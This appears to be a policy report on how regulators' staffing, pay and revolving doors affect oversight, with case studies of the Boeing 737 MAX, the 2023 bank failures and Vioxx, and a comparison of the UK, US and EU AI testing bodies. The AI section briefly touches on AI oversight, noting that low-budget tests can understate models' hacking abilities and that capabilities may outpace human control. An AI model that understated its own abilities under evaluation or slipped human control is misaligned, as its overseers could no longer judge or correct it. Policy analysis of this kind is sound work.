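Duchin, Kalmenovitz and Wang followed the careers of 1,338 senior federal regulators from 2000 to 2022 and found that those who had moved between government and business enforced the rules more strictly. This is a correlation, and a government that wants strict enforcement may choose leaders with wide experience. Senior officials probably deserve more study than they have had. Cox and Thomas (2019), in *Revolving Elites*, considered the research on ordinary SEC enforcement staff inconclusive and focused on the agency's leaders instead.

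### Where leniency appears

The results look less contradictory when we group them by the direction of the job move, the kind of decision and who can see the work.

| Study | Move | Decision | Who can see it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| deHaan and colleagues | SEC to law firms | How hard to press a filed case | Courts, press and law firms | Mostly tougher |
| Miller and Curry | Prosecutors to private practice | How to treat a corporate defendant | The outcome is public, the bargaining mostly private | More lenient |
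| Tabakovic and Wollmann | Patent office to law firms | Whether to grant a patent | Mainly the applicant's law firm | More lenient |
| Kalmenovitz and colleagues | Hoped-for moves to industry | Whether to bring a case | Nobody outside sees a case that never begins | More lenient |
| Toynbee and co-authors | Accounting firms to SEC | Whether to query a company's accounts | A missed error may never come to light | More lenient at first |
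| Duchin and colleagues | Senior officials, both ways | How strictly to enforce the rules | Public and politicians | Stricter |

Whether overseers are leaving for industry or arriving from it explains little about how lenient they are, since both groups include lenient and strict ones. The kind of decision seems to matter more. These overseers have been most lenient when they could help a firm by doing nothing or by approving an application, and tough once the agency had committed to a public fight. Hardly anyone will criticise an examiner for granting one more patent, and a lawyer cannot impress a future employer by losing in court.

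This pattern comes from a handful of studies of different agencies, none of them designed to test it. Some evidence also points the other way, since deHaan and colleagues found no difference in how SEC lawyers behaved in cases that attracted a lot of media attention. Visibility may therefore matter less than whether a supervisor or court will check the decision. At the patent office, an extreme case, supervisors approve most work with little scrutiny.

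Individual drug reviewers probably have much less discretion than patent examiners. Joshua Sharfstein, a former deputy head of the FDA, told KFF Health News that the process had so many checks that one reviewer could hardly do anything improper without someone noticing. If he is right, the patent results should not carry over to the FDA, but nobody has run the same test there.

### What a count of departures leaves out

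Two doctors, Jeffrey Bien and Vinay Prasad, followed 55 FDA staff who had reviewed cancer and blood-disease drugs between 2001 and 2010. KFF Health News' *When Drug Reviewers Leave The FDA, They Often Work For Pharma* reports that 26 of them had left the agency and 15 of those later worked or consulted for drug companies. The true number may be higher because Bien and Prasad could not trace everyone's later jobs, according to The Hospitalist.

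Prasad wondered whether a reviewer who hoped to work for a company would give it the benefit of the doubt. The number of reviewers who left for industry doesn't show whether this happens. Two agencies could each lose 15 of 55 reviewers to industry, with companies hiring the reviewers who caught the most errors at one agency and those who caught the fewest at the other. To distinguish these two very different problems, researchers would have to compare the reviewers' decisions, including their votes to reject drugs, but the FDA keeps its rejection documents secret.

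A low count would not prove much either. Specialists in cancer drugs have few places to work besides hospitals, universities and drug companies, so if no company ever wanted an agency's reviewers, they might not be very good. The patent study also shows that overseers can favour firms that never hire them.

Counts also depend heavily on what researchers include. *Foot Out the Door*, a study of officials in the George W. Bush and Obama administrations, found that only about 6.5 percent of those who left became registered lobbyists. The figure for departing cancer-drug reviewers is far higher, at 58 percent, but it covers everyone who went to industry, and most people who join a company never register as lobbyists. Moving into business also doesn't always mean joining a regulated firm. *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025) describes a sample of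 495 people who went from government to large US companies, of whom only 128 joined a company in the sector where they had previously worked.

There is very little evidence on aviation. Kalmenovitz and colleagues' review of earlier research mentions bank regulators, patent examiners, utility commissioners, legislators and auditors, but no aircraft inspectors or certification engineers. The patent method would be hard to apply because it relied on a million similar decisions, and regulators approve few new aircraft designs. There are also few large manufacturers, so it would be hard to find a comparison firm that an engineer did not hope to work for.

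Career records also would not show any pressure on the manufacturers' engineers who do the FAA's delegated checks, since they can face it without changing jobs.

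## What official inquiries said about staffing after failures

After a serious failure, investigators can often read a company's internal emails and interview its engineers and the officials who oversaw them. This can show who knew about a problem and whom they told, which staff totals and career records don't. The fullest such record is about the Boeing 737 MAX, an airliner that entered service in 2017. Two crashed within five months of each other, killing 346 people.

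### One FAA office and 1,500 Boeing delegates

The MAX updated a design the FAA first certified in 1967. Its larger engines, mounted differently, made it less stable in some conditions. To compensate, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS used one sensor at a time to measure the aircraft's angle to the oncoming air. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), false sensor readings made MCAS push the nose down more than 20 times on Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and four times on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 the following March.

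The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had 45 staff, while about 1,500 Boeing employees, known as delegates, carried out checks on the agency's behalf. These figures come from the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), written by a team from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities. Only 24 of the 45 were engineers, and six of those were senior. The engineers approved the parts of a design that the FAA had not delegated and supervised the delegates' work on the rest. The office had two technical staff for each of Boeing's aircraft programmes, and some of them were new to the job. Other official counts put the office at 42 or 47 people.

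The FAA had one employee for every 33 delegates, and one FAA engineer for every 62. But the delegates were also checking the aircraft, so these ratios are alarming only if the FAA could not rely on their checks.

The FAA delegated more of the 737 MAX's certification to Boeing as the project went on. In 2013 it delegated 28 of the 87 certification tasks. By November 2016, four months before it approved the aircraft, Boeing had 79 of 91. The FAA at first kept responsibility for the MCAS safety documents, but later delegated that too. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure blamed the extensive delegation on a lack of FAA staff. The Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded more cautiously that staff shortages "may have contributed" to the FAA having too few specialists on the project. It also found that extensive delegation can be safe if the agency stays closely involved.

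### How the FAA missed the software

In 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and judged the result catastrophic. Federal guidance assumes that pilots will respond within four seconds. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that four delegates knew about the test, but it found no evidence that any of them told the FAA, which no rule required them to do.

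In 2013 Boeing employees worried that presenting MCAS as a new function might mean "a greater certification and training impact". They decided to describe it outside the company as an addition to an existing system, and a delegate agreed. Boeing later told the committee that the team had simply chosen to keep the name MCAS. The committee replied that, according to the same record, the name was for internal use.

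Delegates also noticed the weaknesses that later proved fatal. In 2015, one asked whether the failure of a single sensor could set off MCAS. In 2016, after a test pilot had trouble controlling the aircraft, a delegate questioned whether pilots could cope if MCAS activated repeatedly. The FAA did not hear about this second concern. Boeing reviewed it, decided the design broke no real requirement, and made minor adjustments.

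In March 2016 Boeing managers approved a redesign that gave MCAS more power to move the tail at low speed. Hours later the company asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who granted the request did not learn of the redesign until after the first crash. The committee could not tell whether Boeing had coordinated the two steps.

Boeing's paperwork did not make up for this silence. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing had assessed the safety of Revision C of the software requirements, which covered only high speeds. Revision D added low speeds, and the FAA certified Revision E. Boeing had not updated the assessment because it considered high speed the critical case. Boeing also spread its description of MCAS across several documents, many of them revisions of documents for the previous 737. The FAA received only a summary of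 the hazard analysis, too late to influence the design.

*Watchdog highlights 'weaknesses' in FAA oversight, urges further reform* (Gates, 2021) describes an audit by the Transportation Department's inspector general, which found that FAA test pilots knew about the change in the summer of 2016. Boeing had also mentioned it in briefings to various FAA staff, but played down its importance. The agency's engineers did not fully understand MCAS until after the Lion Air crash.

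In January 2019 the FAA began to question Boeing about MCAS in detail. It then drafted a report concluding that an independent reviewer could not have fully understood the system from Boeing's safety assessment. Managers were still reviewing the draft when the second aircraft crashed. If the draft was right, more engineers would have achieved little by reading the same documents, but they might have helped by asking Boeing questions, since the FAA learned a good deal once it started asking. The Joint Authorities Technical Review believed that FAA involvement in certifying MCAS would probably have led to a safer design.

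A shortage of staff also helps explain why the delegates said so little. Under the older system, individual delegates dealt regularly with a contact at the FAA. Under the newer one, Boeing appoints and manages its delegates, and its managers stand between them and the agency's experts. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure reports that this was partly meant to reduce how many questions reached those experts. A delegate with a concern had to try to resolve it within Boeing first. Delegates could contact the FAA directly only to clarify an accepted way of showing compliance, and then had to send Boeing's unit a summary of the conversation. As a result, the experts also missed some of the warnings they needed.

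Delegates had other reasons to keep quiet. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 percent of respondents said they had faced undue pressure, and 29 percent worried about what would happen if they reported it. Two senior managers on the MAX programme told the committee that they knew of the survey but did not consider undue pressure a significant issue.

FAA engineers who objected could not count on their own managers' support. The committee describes how managers overruled the agency's experts on lightning protection for another Boeing aircraft, the 787. In an FAA staff survey that ended in early 2020, one employee compared meetings with Boeing to "a knife fight with Nerf weapons". About 52 percent of respondents thought the agency had too few resources and people devoted to safety. However, only a quarter of staff replied, and unhappy employees may have been more likely to reply.

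### What the MAX inquiries put first

None of the main inquiries put the size of the FAA's workforce first. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure grouped its findings under five themes: Boeing's race to compete with a new Airbus model, faulty design assumptions, concealment, delegates' conflicts of interest and Boeing's influence over the FAA's management. The committee called the result regulatory capture, but it also thought the agency lacked the staff to oversee Boeing properly.

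In its 2021 audit, the DOT Office of Inspector General first faulted the FAA's guidance, which did not deal adequately with new technology in existing aircraft models. It found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process. Gates explains that this process relied on the manufacturer to identify significant changes. Boeing did not identify MCAS as one, so the FAA did not focus on it. A larger FAA office following the same process could have made the same mistake.

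The best evidence that staffing mattered comes from before the crashes. The DOT Office of Inspector General (2015) examined the FAA's oversight of delegates after Representative Peter DeFazio asked whether the agency had the resources for it. The audit found that the FAA had no comprehensive way to work out how many staff it needed, and that many of the problems its inspectors found were paperwork errors rather than threats to safety. In February 2017, a month before the FAA certified the MAX, unions representing FAA staff warned that the Boeing office was putting certification ahead of oversight. DeFazio and the unions were not neutral observers, since he later led the House investigation and unions have an interest in more hiring, but they raised their concerns without knowing that the MAX would crash.

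### Reform and the door plug

The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020 gave the FAA a say in appointing individual delegates and restricted delegation of critical design features until the agency had checked the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots would react. It also allowed larger penalties for putting delegates under pressure. According to Fierce Sensors' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*, Boeing had settled two earlier cases involving alleged pressure on delegates for $1.21 million. Boeing's revenue in 2020 was about $58 billion, or roughly $1.21 million every 11 minutes.

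The reforms did not end the conflict of interest. A later report by the Senate Commerce Committee found that the FAA was still investigating pressure on Boeing's delegates. The act also required an outside assessment, published as the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review*. The panel thought Boeing had made retaliation harder by reorganising the delegates' management, but that managers could still punish them through decisions on pay and layoffs.

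In January 2024 a door plug, a panel that covers an unused exit, blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX as it climbed from Portland, Oregon. Nobody was seriously injured. Workers at Boeing's factory had removed the plug for a repair and put it back without the four bolts that hold it in place. In 2025 the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US air accidents, blamed the accident mainly on Boeing's failure to give its workers adequate training, guidance and supervision for removing and replacing parts. The board said the FAA contributed because the agency's inspections and audits had failed to make Boeing correct a recurring problem.

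More direct FAA checking did not prevent this accident. After the MAX crashes, the agency took back from Boeing the job of issuing each new MAX's final safety certificate, so the FAA itself had certified the Alaska Airlines aircraft. But an inspector looking at a finished cabin cannot see bolts behind a wall panel. To catch the error, someone would have had to follow the repair or notice that its records were missing.

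*FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (DOT Office of Inspector General, 2024) concluded that the FAA's methods for finding and fixing these issues were not effective. The audit made 16 recommendations, according to FLYING's *DOT Audit*.

The FAA has since returned some work to Boeing. In 2025 it renewed the company's delegated authority until mid-2028. That September it let Boeing resume issuing final certificates for some MAX and 787 aircraft, with company delegates and FAA inspectors alternating weeks. The FAA argued that this would free its inspectors to watch production more closely. The door plug failure suggests this could be a better use of their time, if they spend it on the factory floor. Two of the inspector general's 14 recommendations from 2021 are still listed as open, including one to update the rule on changes to existing aircraft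 designs.

### Two banks that failed in March 2023

Silicon Valley Bank lent to technology companies and held their deposits. It invested heavily in long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose, and depositors rushed to withdraw their money. California's regulator closed it on 10 March 2023. The Federal Reserve (2023), its main federal supervisor, put the bank's directors and managers first among the causes. It then blamed its own supervisors, who did not fully appreciate the bank's weaknesses as it grew and did not do enough to make sure the bank fixed the weaknesses they found.

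Scheduled supervision hours for Silicon Valley Bank fell by more than 40 percent between 2017 and 2020, according to *Key Takeaways From Regulatory Review of Bank Failures*, a press article about the official reviews. The bank's assets more than doubled over the same period. Eisenbach and colleagues estimate that a bank that doubles in size needs about 50 percent more hours to stay equally safe. On that basis, by 2020 Silicon Valley Bank was getting about 40 percent of the hours it needed to stay as safe as it was in 2017.

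Staffing also lagged at the Federal Reserve, whose review reported that its supervisory workforce shrank by 3 percent between 2016 and 2022 while the banking industry's assets grew by 37 percent.

But the supervisors knew about many of the bank's problems. When it failed, it had 31 unresolved supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks. In 2020, 2021 and 2022, examiners noticed weaknesses in how it managed interest-rate risk, but they did not issue a formal finding on the subject until November 2022. They planned to lower the bank's rating for this risk, but the bank failed first. More examiners might have spotted the problems earlier or had more time to press for fixes, but they would not have helped much if the agency was reluctant to act on what it already knew.

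The fourth cause the Federal Reserve gave for Silicon Valley Bank's failure was a policy of looser standards and less assertive supervision. bankregblog, in *The Fed's Report on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank*, called such conclusions the most interesting in the review but also the most nebulous. Staff described a change in culture and expectations, which is hard to measure. The review was also a self-assessment led by Michael Barr, who had become head of supervision in 2022, so it was convenient to blame his predecessor's policies. American Action Forum's *A Mea Culpa From the Fed* argued that the review should have blamed inflation and the Federal Reserve's own interest-rate rises rather than looser regulation.

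Signature Bank in New York failed two days after Silicon Valley Bank, and a shortage of examiners more clearly affected its supervision. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), its main federal supervisor, reviewed its own work there from 2017 onwards. It found that an average of about 40 percent of the positions for examining large banks in its New York region had been vacant or filled by temporary staff since 2020. The FDIC struggled to keep a full team on Signature, and finished some reviews late or not at all. But it called poor management the root cause of the failure. The bank had grown quickly on deposits that customers could withdraw at any time, without adequate plans for a run.

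### Vioxx and the smaller office

In 2004 the drug company Merck withdrew Vioxx, a painkiller millions of people had taken, after a trial showed that it increased the risk of heart attacks and strokes. The FDA asked the Institute of Medicine, an independent body that advises the US government, to examine how the country monitors drug safety. Its 2006 report, *The Future of Drug Safety*, described an imbalance between the FDA office that approved new drugs and the office, several times smaller, that watched for harm once they were on sale.

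The smaller office also had less authority. It could recommend a warning or a withdrawal, but the larger office made the decision. Officials who had approved a drug therefore helped decide whether the approval had been a mistake. The Institute recommended putting safety staff on the teams that review new drugs and giving the two offices joint authority after approval. It also asked for more money and staff. Without joint authority, extra safety staff could have made more recommendations, but the larger office could still have overruled them.

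User fees had widened the gap. The 1992 law let the FDA spend companies' fees on reviewing applications but not on monitoring drugs already on sale, and Congress only partly relaxed this restriction in 2002. Companies had a much stronger reason to pay for faster approvals than for staff to look for side effects.

Staffing alone does not explain the delay in changing Vioxx's label. A trial published in 2000 found more heart attacks among people taking Vioxx than among those taking an older painkiller. FDA advisers discussed the results in February 2001, but the new label did not appear until April 2002. The FDA had to negotiate the wording with Merck because it had no power to require such changes until Congress granted it in 2007. The Institute was examining the whole safety system rather than reconstructing the Vioxx case, so it did not estimate how many injuries a larger safety office would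 have prevented.

### The teams that nobody investigated

These inquiries began because something had gone wrong, which makes it hard to judge how much staffing mattered. Suppose there are 100 oversight teams, 80 of them short of staff, and ten teams have a disaster. Even if staffing makes no difference, investigators should find a shortage in about eight of the ten cases. To tell whether staffing mattered, they would need to compare the disaster rate among the 80 with the rate among the other 20. Even then, all ten disasters would fall on understaffed teams about one time in ten by chance if staffing made no difference.

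The FAA has long relied on manufacturers' delegates for most certification work, yet US airlines had only one passenger death between 2010 and 2018, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. Because heavy delegation coexisted with this very good safety record, we cannot attribute the crashes to the Boeing office's staff of 45 without knowing how other offices managed. The record does not prove that the arrangement was sound, because crashes are so rare that a weak system can look safe for years.

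Comparisons with cases that did not fail are more useful, but the inquiries made few of them. The Joint Authorities Technical Review observed that the FAA had let Boeing's delegates accept many of the plans for how the company would prove the MAX safe. This did not appear to be common at other manufacturers, though the review had not studied them exhaustively. The fall in the Federal Reserve's total workforce explains little about Silicon Valley Bank's failure, since it also affected banks that survived. The cut in supervisors' hours at that bank and its unusually large number of unresolved findings are more informative.

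Investigators also work in hindsight, which makes a missed warning look more obvious than it did at the time. They can go straight to the MCAS papers, while FAA engineers in 2016 had many long documents and no reason to think that this system would be the fatal one.

Politics can affect which causes an inquiry emphasises. Democratic staff wrote the House report on the MAX, and the committee's Republicans called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. The international review and the inspector general also found that the FAA had poorly understood MCAS and that delegates had faced pressure, so those findings do not depend on the committee's politics. Whether the main explanation is capture, bad guidance or too few engineers is more open to dispute.

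Audits of offices that have not had a disaster would help fill the gap. The 2015 audit came close, but a worried congressman had requested it. An inspector general could choose offices at random, record their staffing and what they missed, and check several years later which ones had problems.

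## Staff, pay and results at government AI institutes

The government bodies that check AI are too new to have a long record of staffing and failures. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) dates from November 2023, and the others are no older. But AISI, its American counterpart CAISI and the EU AI Office differ widely in funding, staff and legal powers. AISI and CAISI have tested some of the same models, which makes a rough comparison possible.

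AISI had over 100 technical staff according to the latest official count, in its parent department's annual report for the year to March 2026 (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology [DSIT], 2026). The latest count of all AISI staff is from August 2025, when it had about 250 people, about 90 of them technical, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. That article, published in autumn 2025, also reports that the whole AI Office had more than 125 people. By summer 2026, the two AI Office units that deal with compliance and with the risks of the most advanced models had 71 people between them, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. The Commission expected to add about 40 posts to these units during 2027.

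CAISI's size is the least certain. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, from mid-2026, reports that AISI had more than three times as many staff as CAISI, which would give CAISI about 80 at most. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, puts CAISI's budget at $10 million a year.

| | UK AISI | CAISSI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| All staff | About 250 (August 2025) | Probably under 80 (estimate, mid-2026) | More than 125 (autumn 2025) |
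| Technical or specialist staff | More than 100 (year to March 2026) | Not reported | 71 in the compliance and safety units, not all technical (summer 2026) |
| Budget | £66 million a year, about $89 million (undated, 2025–26) | $10 million a year (November 2026), plus a $10 million loan over two years | €46.5 million, about $55 million (reported in 2025) |
| Advertised pay | £65,000–£145,000, about $88,000–$196,000 (undated advertisement) | Not reported | $55,000–$120,000, lightly taxed (autumn 2025) |
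| Power over developers | None (November 2026) | None (mid-2026) | Can demand documents and access, order changes and impose fines (since August 2026) |

Estimates of the funding gap differ depending on whether they include the loan. ABC News counts only the $10 million from Congress and puts CAISI's budget at about an eighth of AISI's. Transformer adds half of the loan, for a total of $15 million for the year, and puts AISI's budget at almost six times CAISI's.

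AISI has nearly six times the money and a little over three times the staff, so it can spend up to twice as much per person. The extra money matters because testing a model takes a lot of computing. In July 2026 AISI warned that cheap tests can understate a model's hacking abilities, and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). A competent tester with a small computing budget could report that a model had failed a task it would have managed with more attempts. AISI also has priority access to public computing facilities worth more than £1.5 billion, so its budget probably understates its advantage.

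In June 2026, a House committee worked on a bill that would raise CAISI's funding to $20 million, the most that House spending rules then allowed. Another draft bill, the Great American AI Act, would authorise $100 million, slightly more than AISI gets, but its sponsors had not introduced it when Transformer described it.

### Twenty testers per company, or one for every 200 builders

If we count OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI as the frontier developers, AISI has about 20 technical staff per developer. The AI Office's two units have 14 people per developer, and CAISI has 16 at most. These numbers are respectable by the standards of older regulators. The New York Fed's teams for the largest banks had the equivalent of 8 to 21 people each in 2014, and the FAA office that oversaw Boeing had 45.

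The AI Office has far fewer staff per company if we count all the companies it must supervise, because its rules also cover general-purpose models well behind the frontier. By mid-September 2025, 27 companies had signed its code of practice. The 71 people amount to fewer than three per signatory.

The number of people who build frontier models is harder to establish, since Google and Meta also employ many people who do other work. If the five companies had 20,000 builders between them, AISI would have one technical employee for every 200 builders, and CAISI would have one employee of any kind for every 250 or more. Both ratios are far worse than the FAA's one employee for every 33 Boeing delegates. They are better than the one supervisor for every 300 finance workers in Britain in 2011, but most finance workers don't design new products.

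The two ratios can also move in opposite directions. Between August 2025 and March 2026, AISI's technical staff grew from about 90 to just over 100 while the list of leading developers hardly changed, so its staff per developer rose from about 18 to 20. But AISI's staff per builder fell if the developers' workforces grew by more than about 11 percent in those months, as they almost certainly did.

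For testing, the number of models is probably a better denominator than either. DSIT reports that AISI had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models by the time of its annual report, or roughly one a month since it began. A developer that doubles its workforce without releasing more models does not double AISI's testing work. It may still have twice as many internal experiments, safety claims and security practices for an outsider to check, but AISI has no right to see those.

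### How AISI hired

The AI Security Institute (AISI) pays its specialists well above normal civil service rates by adding an allowance to an ordinary salary. Its *Expression of Interest*, an advertisement for researchers and engineers, lists five levels. At the lowest, the base salary is £39,850 and the "technical allowance" is between £25,150 and £35,150. At the highest, the base is £74,605 and the allowance is £70,395, nearly half of the £145,000 total. The government also contributes 28.97 percent of base salary to each person's pension. Because the allowance is excluded, the contribution for someone at the top level is about £21,600 a year instead of £42,000.

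Even with the allowance, AISI cannot match what the companies pay. Transformer reports that technical workers at top AI companies can easily earn packages worth $1 million or more, at least five times AISI's highest salary. Philippon and Reshef found that ordinary finance workers earned a premium of about 50 percent. By that standard, AISI's staff have a much larger financial incentive to move to industry, although company packages often include shares whose value can fall.

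But AISI needs only about a hundred technical people, and it can offer them some things that a company can't. The advertisement mentions early access to several companies' models, freedom from "product pressure" and direct contact with the Prime Minister's office. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, judge that AISI has brought top technical talent into government despite the lower pay. Salaries alone don't show how many of its staff turned down a seven-figure offer and how many never had one. Those who turned one down would narrow the expertise gap more, but they would also lose more money each year by staying.

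Slow hiring was a separate problem. British law normally requires fair and open competition for civil service jobs, which takes time, while AI companies often take a candidate from application to first day in a week. The Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) describes how AISI asked for help with hiring faster in 2024. The commission, which regulates civil service hiring, can allow exceptions where the needs of the service justify them. It tried a new method, "Class Approvals", which let AISI hire a small number of people for certain kinds of role without an open competition. AISI had to put candidates through several technical and behavioural interviews and report regularly on its use of the exceptions. The commission then raised the limit on the number of hires and offered the method to other organisations.

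Open competition exists partly to stop officials from giving jobs to friends, and an institute that recruits from a few companies and research groups will often hire people its staff already know. The interviews and reporting reduce the risk of favoritism. The commission also publishes the exceptions it approves for senior posts. These exceptions are meant to bring in specialists for a fixed period, so they may lead to faster turnover than normal civil service hiring.

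### Why the AI Office struggled

The AI Office hired more slowly than AISI, even though it had a law to enforce and a deadline, and AISI had neither. Transformer's 2025 article attributes this to low and rigid pay, a hiring process that takes several months, and a rule that staff must be EU citizens. Some candidates took other jobs while they waited. The Office also faces political pressure to balance the EU's 27 nationalities among its staff. AISI can hire people of almost any nationality for many technical roles, and it is in London, where many European AI researchers already work.

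Pay may explain less of the gap in hiring than the advertised salaries suggest. The top salary is about $120,000 at the AI Office and £145,000 (about $196,000) at AISI. But British income tax and national insurance take nearly two-fifths of AISI's, leaving roughly $120,000, while EU staff pay little tax. If senior recruits take home similar amounts, the gap is more likely explained by the slow hiring process and the citizenship rule, which excludes Canadian and British researchers whatever the salary.

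A senior appointment could take many months. Applications for a lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024, and the post was still empty the following autumn. By summer 2026 the office had a chief scientific adviser, the Oxford professor Alessandro Abate.

The AI Office has still recruited some well-qualified people. The first member of its safety unit, Jan Brauner, came from Oxford and the research organisation RAND, and others came from Google and AISI. In 2025, at least two people moved from the AI Office to AISI. Government bodies can therefore widen one another's expertise gaps, and a pay rise at one may only draw specialists away from another.

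Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, has argued that the AI Office's compliance and safety units should have at least 200 staff. The organisation Pour Demain recommended at least 160 by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models, according to Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. If the Commission fills the 40 new posts and nobody leaves, the two units will have about 111 staff.

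The office can appoint outside experts to evaluate a model and can draw on a scientific panel of 60. Christoph warns that few people anywhere are qualified to evaluate frontier models. The penalties may also weaken the office's access to information. A developer that refuses to supply documents or access risks a fine of up to 1 percent of turnover or €7.5 million, while one that breaks the main rules risks 3 percent. A company with something serious to hide might prefer the smaller fine, unless it expected the Commission to find out anyway.

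It is too early to judge the AI Office by its enforcement. The Commission began enforcing its law on large online platforms in 2023 and opened proceedings within months, but it imposed no fines from these early cases in the first year, even with a team that was larger than the AI Office's and had experience of competition cases. If the AI Office moves at the same pace, a lack of fines before late 2027 will be weak evidence that it has too few people.

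### What AISI found and CAISSI did not

Comparing AISI with CAISSI is a better way to check whether staffing affects results, because both test models from the same companies and neither can compel access. Transformer compared the documents that developers publish with new models to describe their tests and risks. OpenAI's document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for its Mythos and Fable models both list several vulnerabilities that AISI found, but neither credits CAISSI with finding any.

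AISI and CAISI checked the same models, so differences in model quality cannot explain the result. Agarwal and colleagues likewise compared state and federal supervisors who checked the same banks.

Chance might explain some of the difference in findings. Suppose the two documents credit AISI with six findings. If CAISI has a third of the staff and each person is equally productive, we would expect it to have two, but it would have none about one time in seven. The result fits the idea that more testers find more problems, but two documents are too few to show how much difference the extra testers made.

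The developers also wrote these documents and chose what to include. A company may leave out a finding because it is classified, because the government asked for secrecy, or because the flaw is not yet fixed. CAISSI also seems to have tested the Anthropic model only days before the government took it offline. That may have been too late for the results to appear in the document Anthropic had prepared for the launch.

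CAISSI had other problems that could have reduced its output regardless of its size. In April 2026 the White House removed its new director after four days. The next director resigned within months, and the head of its parent institute has been acting director since. In June the administration stopped CAISSI from publishing its assessments of models, which would have ended publication even with a much larger staff. The ban did not stop it from looking for flaws or telling developers about them, so it does not fully explain the missing credits.

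Changes of leadership may not explain them either. AISI had an interim director from September 2025 and two new directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, by November 2026, and it kept finding vulnerabilities during this period. But nobody outside AISI forced a director out within a week, and staff who have just seen a director removed that way may be more cautious about what they report.

A lack of expertise seems the least likely explanation. According to Transformer, many people think CAISSI has some of the best technical staff in Washington, including Paul Christiano, who used to lead work at OpenAI on making models behave as intended. CAISSI also has to evaluate foreign models and, in theory, coordinate other federal agencies' work on AI risks, so its few experts have to cover a lot. A fairer test would compare CAISSI's credited findings before and after April 2026. If they fell while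 its staff size stayed about the same, politics would be a better explanation than staff size.

### Influence without legal power

The two institutes differ even more in what their findings lead to. CAISSI's director reportedly received a briefing on what Anthropic's model could do, but the centre's own tests seem to have had little effect on the US government's decision to impose export controls. Transformer attributes that decision mainly to a contest among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. CAISSI also played only a marginal part in the decisions to delay and then approve GPT-5.6.

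AISI has more reliable access to the people who make decisions. In November 2026 its directors wrote to the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham (de Zoete and Burnikell, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, 2026). Burnham quoted the letter to a parliamentary committee, including its warning that AI capabilities might advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that Burnham also wants the G20 countries to reach an agreement on AI in 2027 that includes independent verification as a principle.

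AISI's size may have helped, since a larger institute can produce more evidence for a prime minister to use. But its people also hold roles close to government leaders. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, was also the Prime Minister's AI adviser. In September 2026 the government made Leung the institute's vice-chair and security adviser to the government's AI taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). Tripling CAISSI's staff would not give any of them a similar role.

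In the autumn of 2026 officials asked CAISSI's staff to report informally to a White House office. According to ABC News, critics fear that political appointees will soften or suppress findings to please the industry, while others hope that the centre will gain prominence and money. Both could happen, which would leave the centre with enough staff to find many more problems but less freedom to tell the public about them.

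OpenAI has asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support. This is surprising if companies that can launch without approval have little reason to want a well-staffed overseer. One possible explanation is that OpenAI wants enough government testers to clear its products quickly, because the government held up GPT-5.6 even though no law required the company to wait. Drug companies agreed to pay for more FDA reviewers for a similar reason. OpenAI may also want the government's tests to replace stricter rules, or may simply think the tests are useful.

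### Seventeen days without early access

On 24 September 2026 Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI new models until US agencies had reviewed them. According to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), a Reuters story, the White House wanted to make sure that American systems were secure before the companies shared models with partners. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes a shorter explanation, "because they're American companies". In July, *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) had reported that the administration was already dictating which companies could use new models from the two developers.

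The administration reversed the request after 17 days. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) cites an 11 October Telegraph report that developers could again share models with AISI before release.

AISI's staff numbers, budget, pay and expertise were the same during those 17 days as before, so none of the usual measures of a staffing gap would have shown the loss. A developer could have released a model in that period without any British test, because products can go ahead by default.

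The request also made AISI's work depend on how fast US agencies could finish theirs. If CAISI carried out the reviews with a staff a third the size of AISI's, a shortage of testers in the US would have delayed testers in Britain.

The White House may not have been the only obstacle. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reports that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model to AISI. Either the company or its home government can end a voluntary arrangement.

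If the AI Security Institute (AISI) lost early access to models, it could still test them after release, including open-weight models, which nobody can withhold because anyone can download and run them. AISI found that two leading open-weight models performed about as well on hacking tasks as the best closed models released four to seven months before them. If AISI had only open-weight models to test, it would therefore learn about the frontier's hacking abilities about half a year late. It would also lose the chance to report flaws in time for developers to fix them before release.

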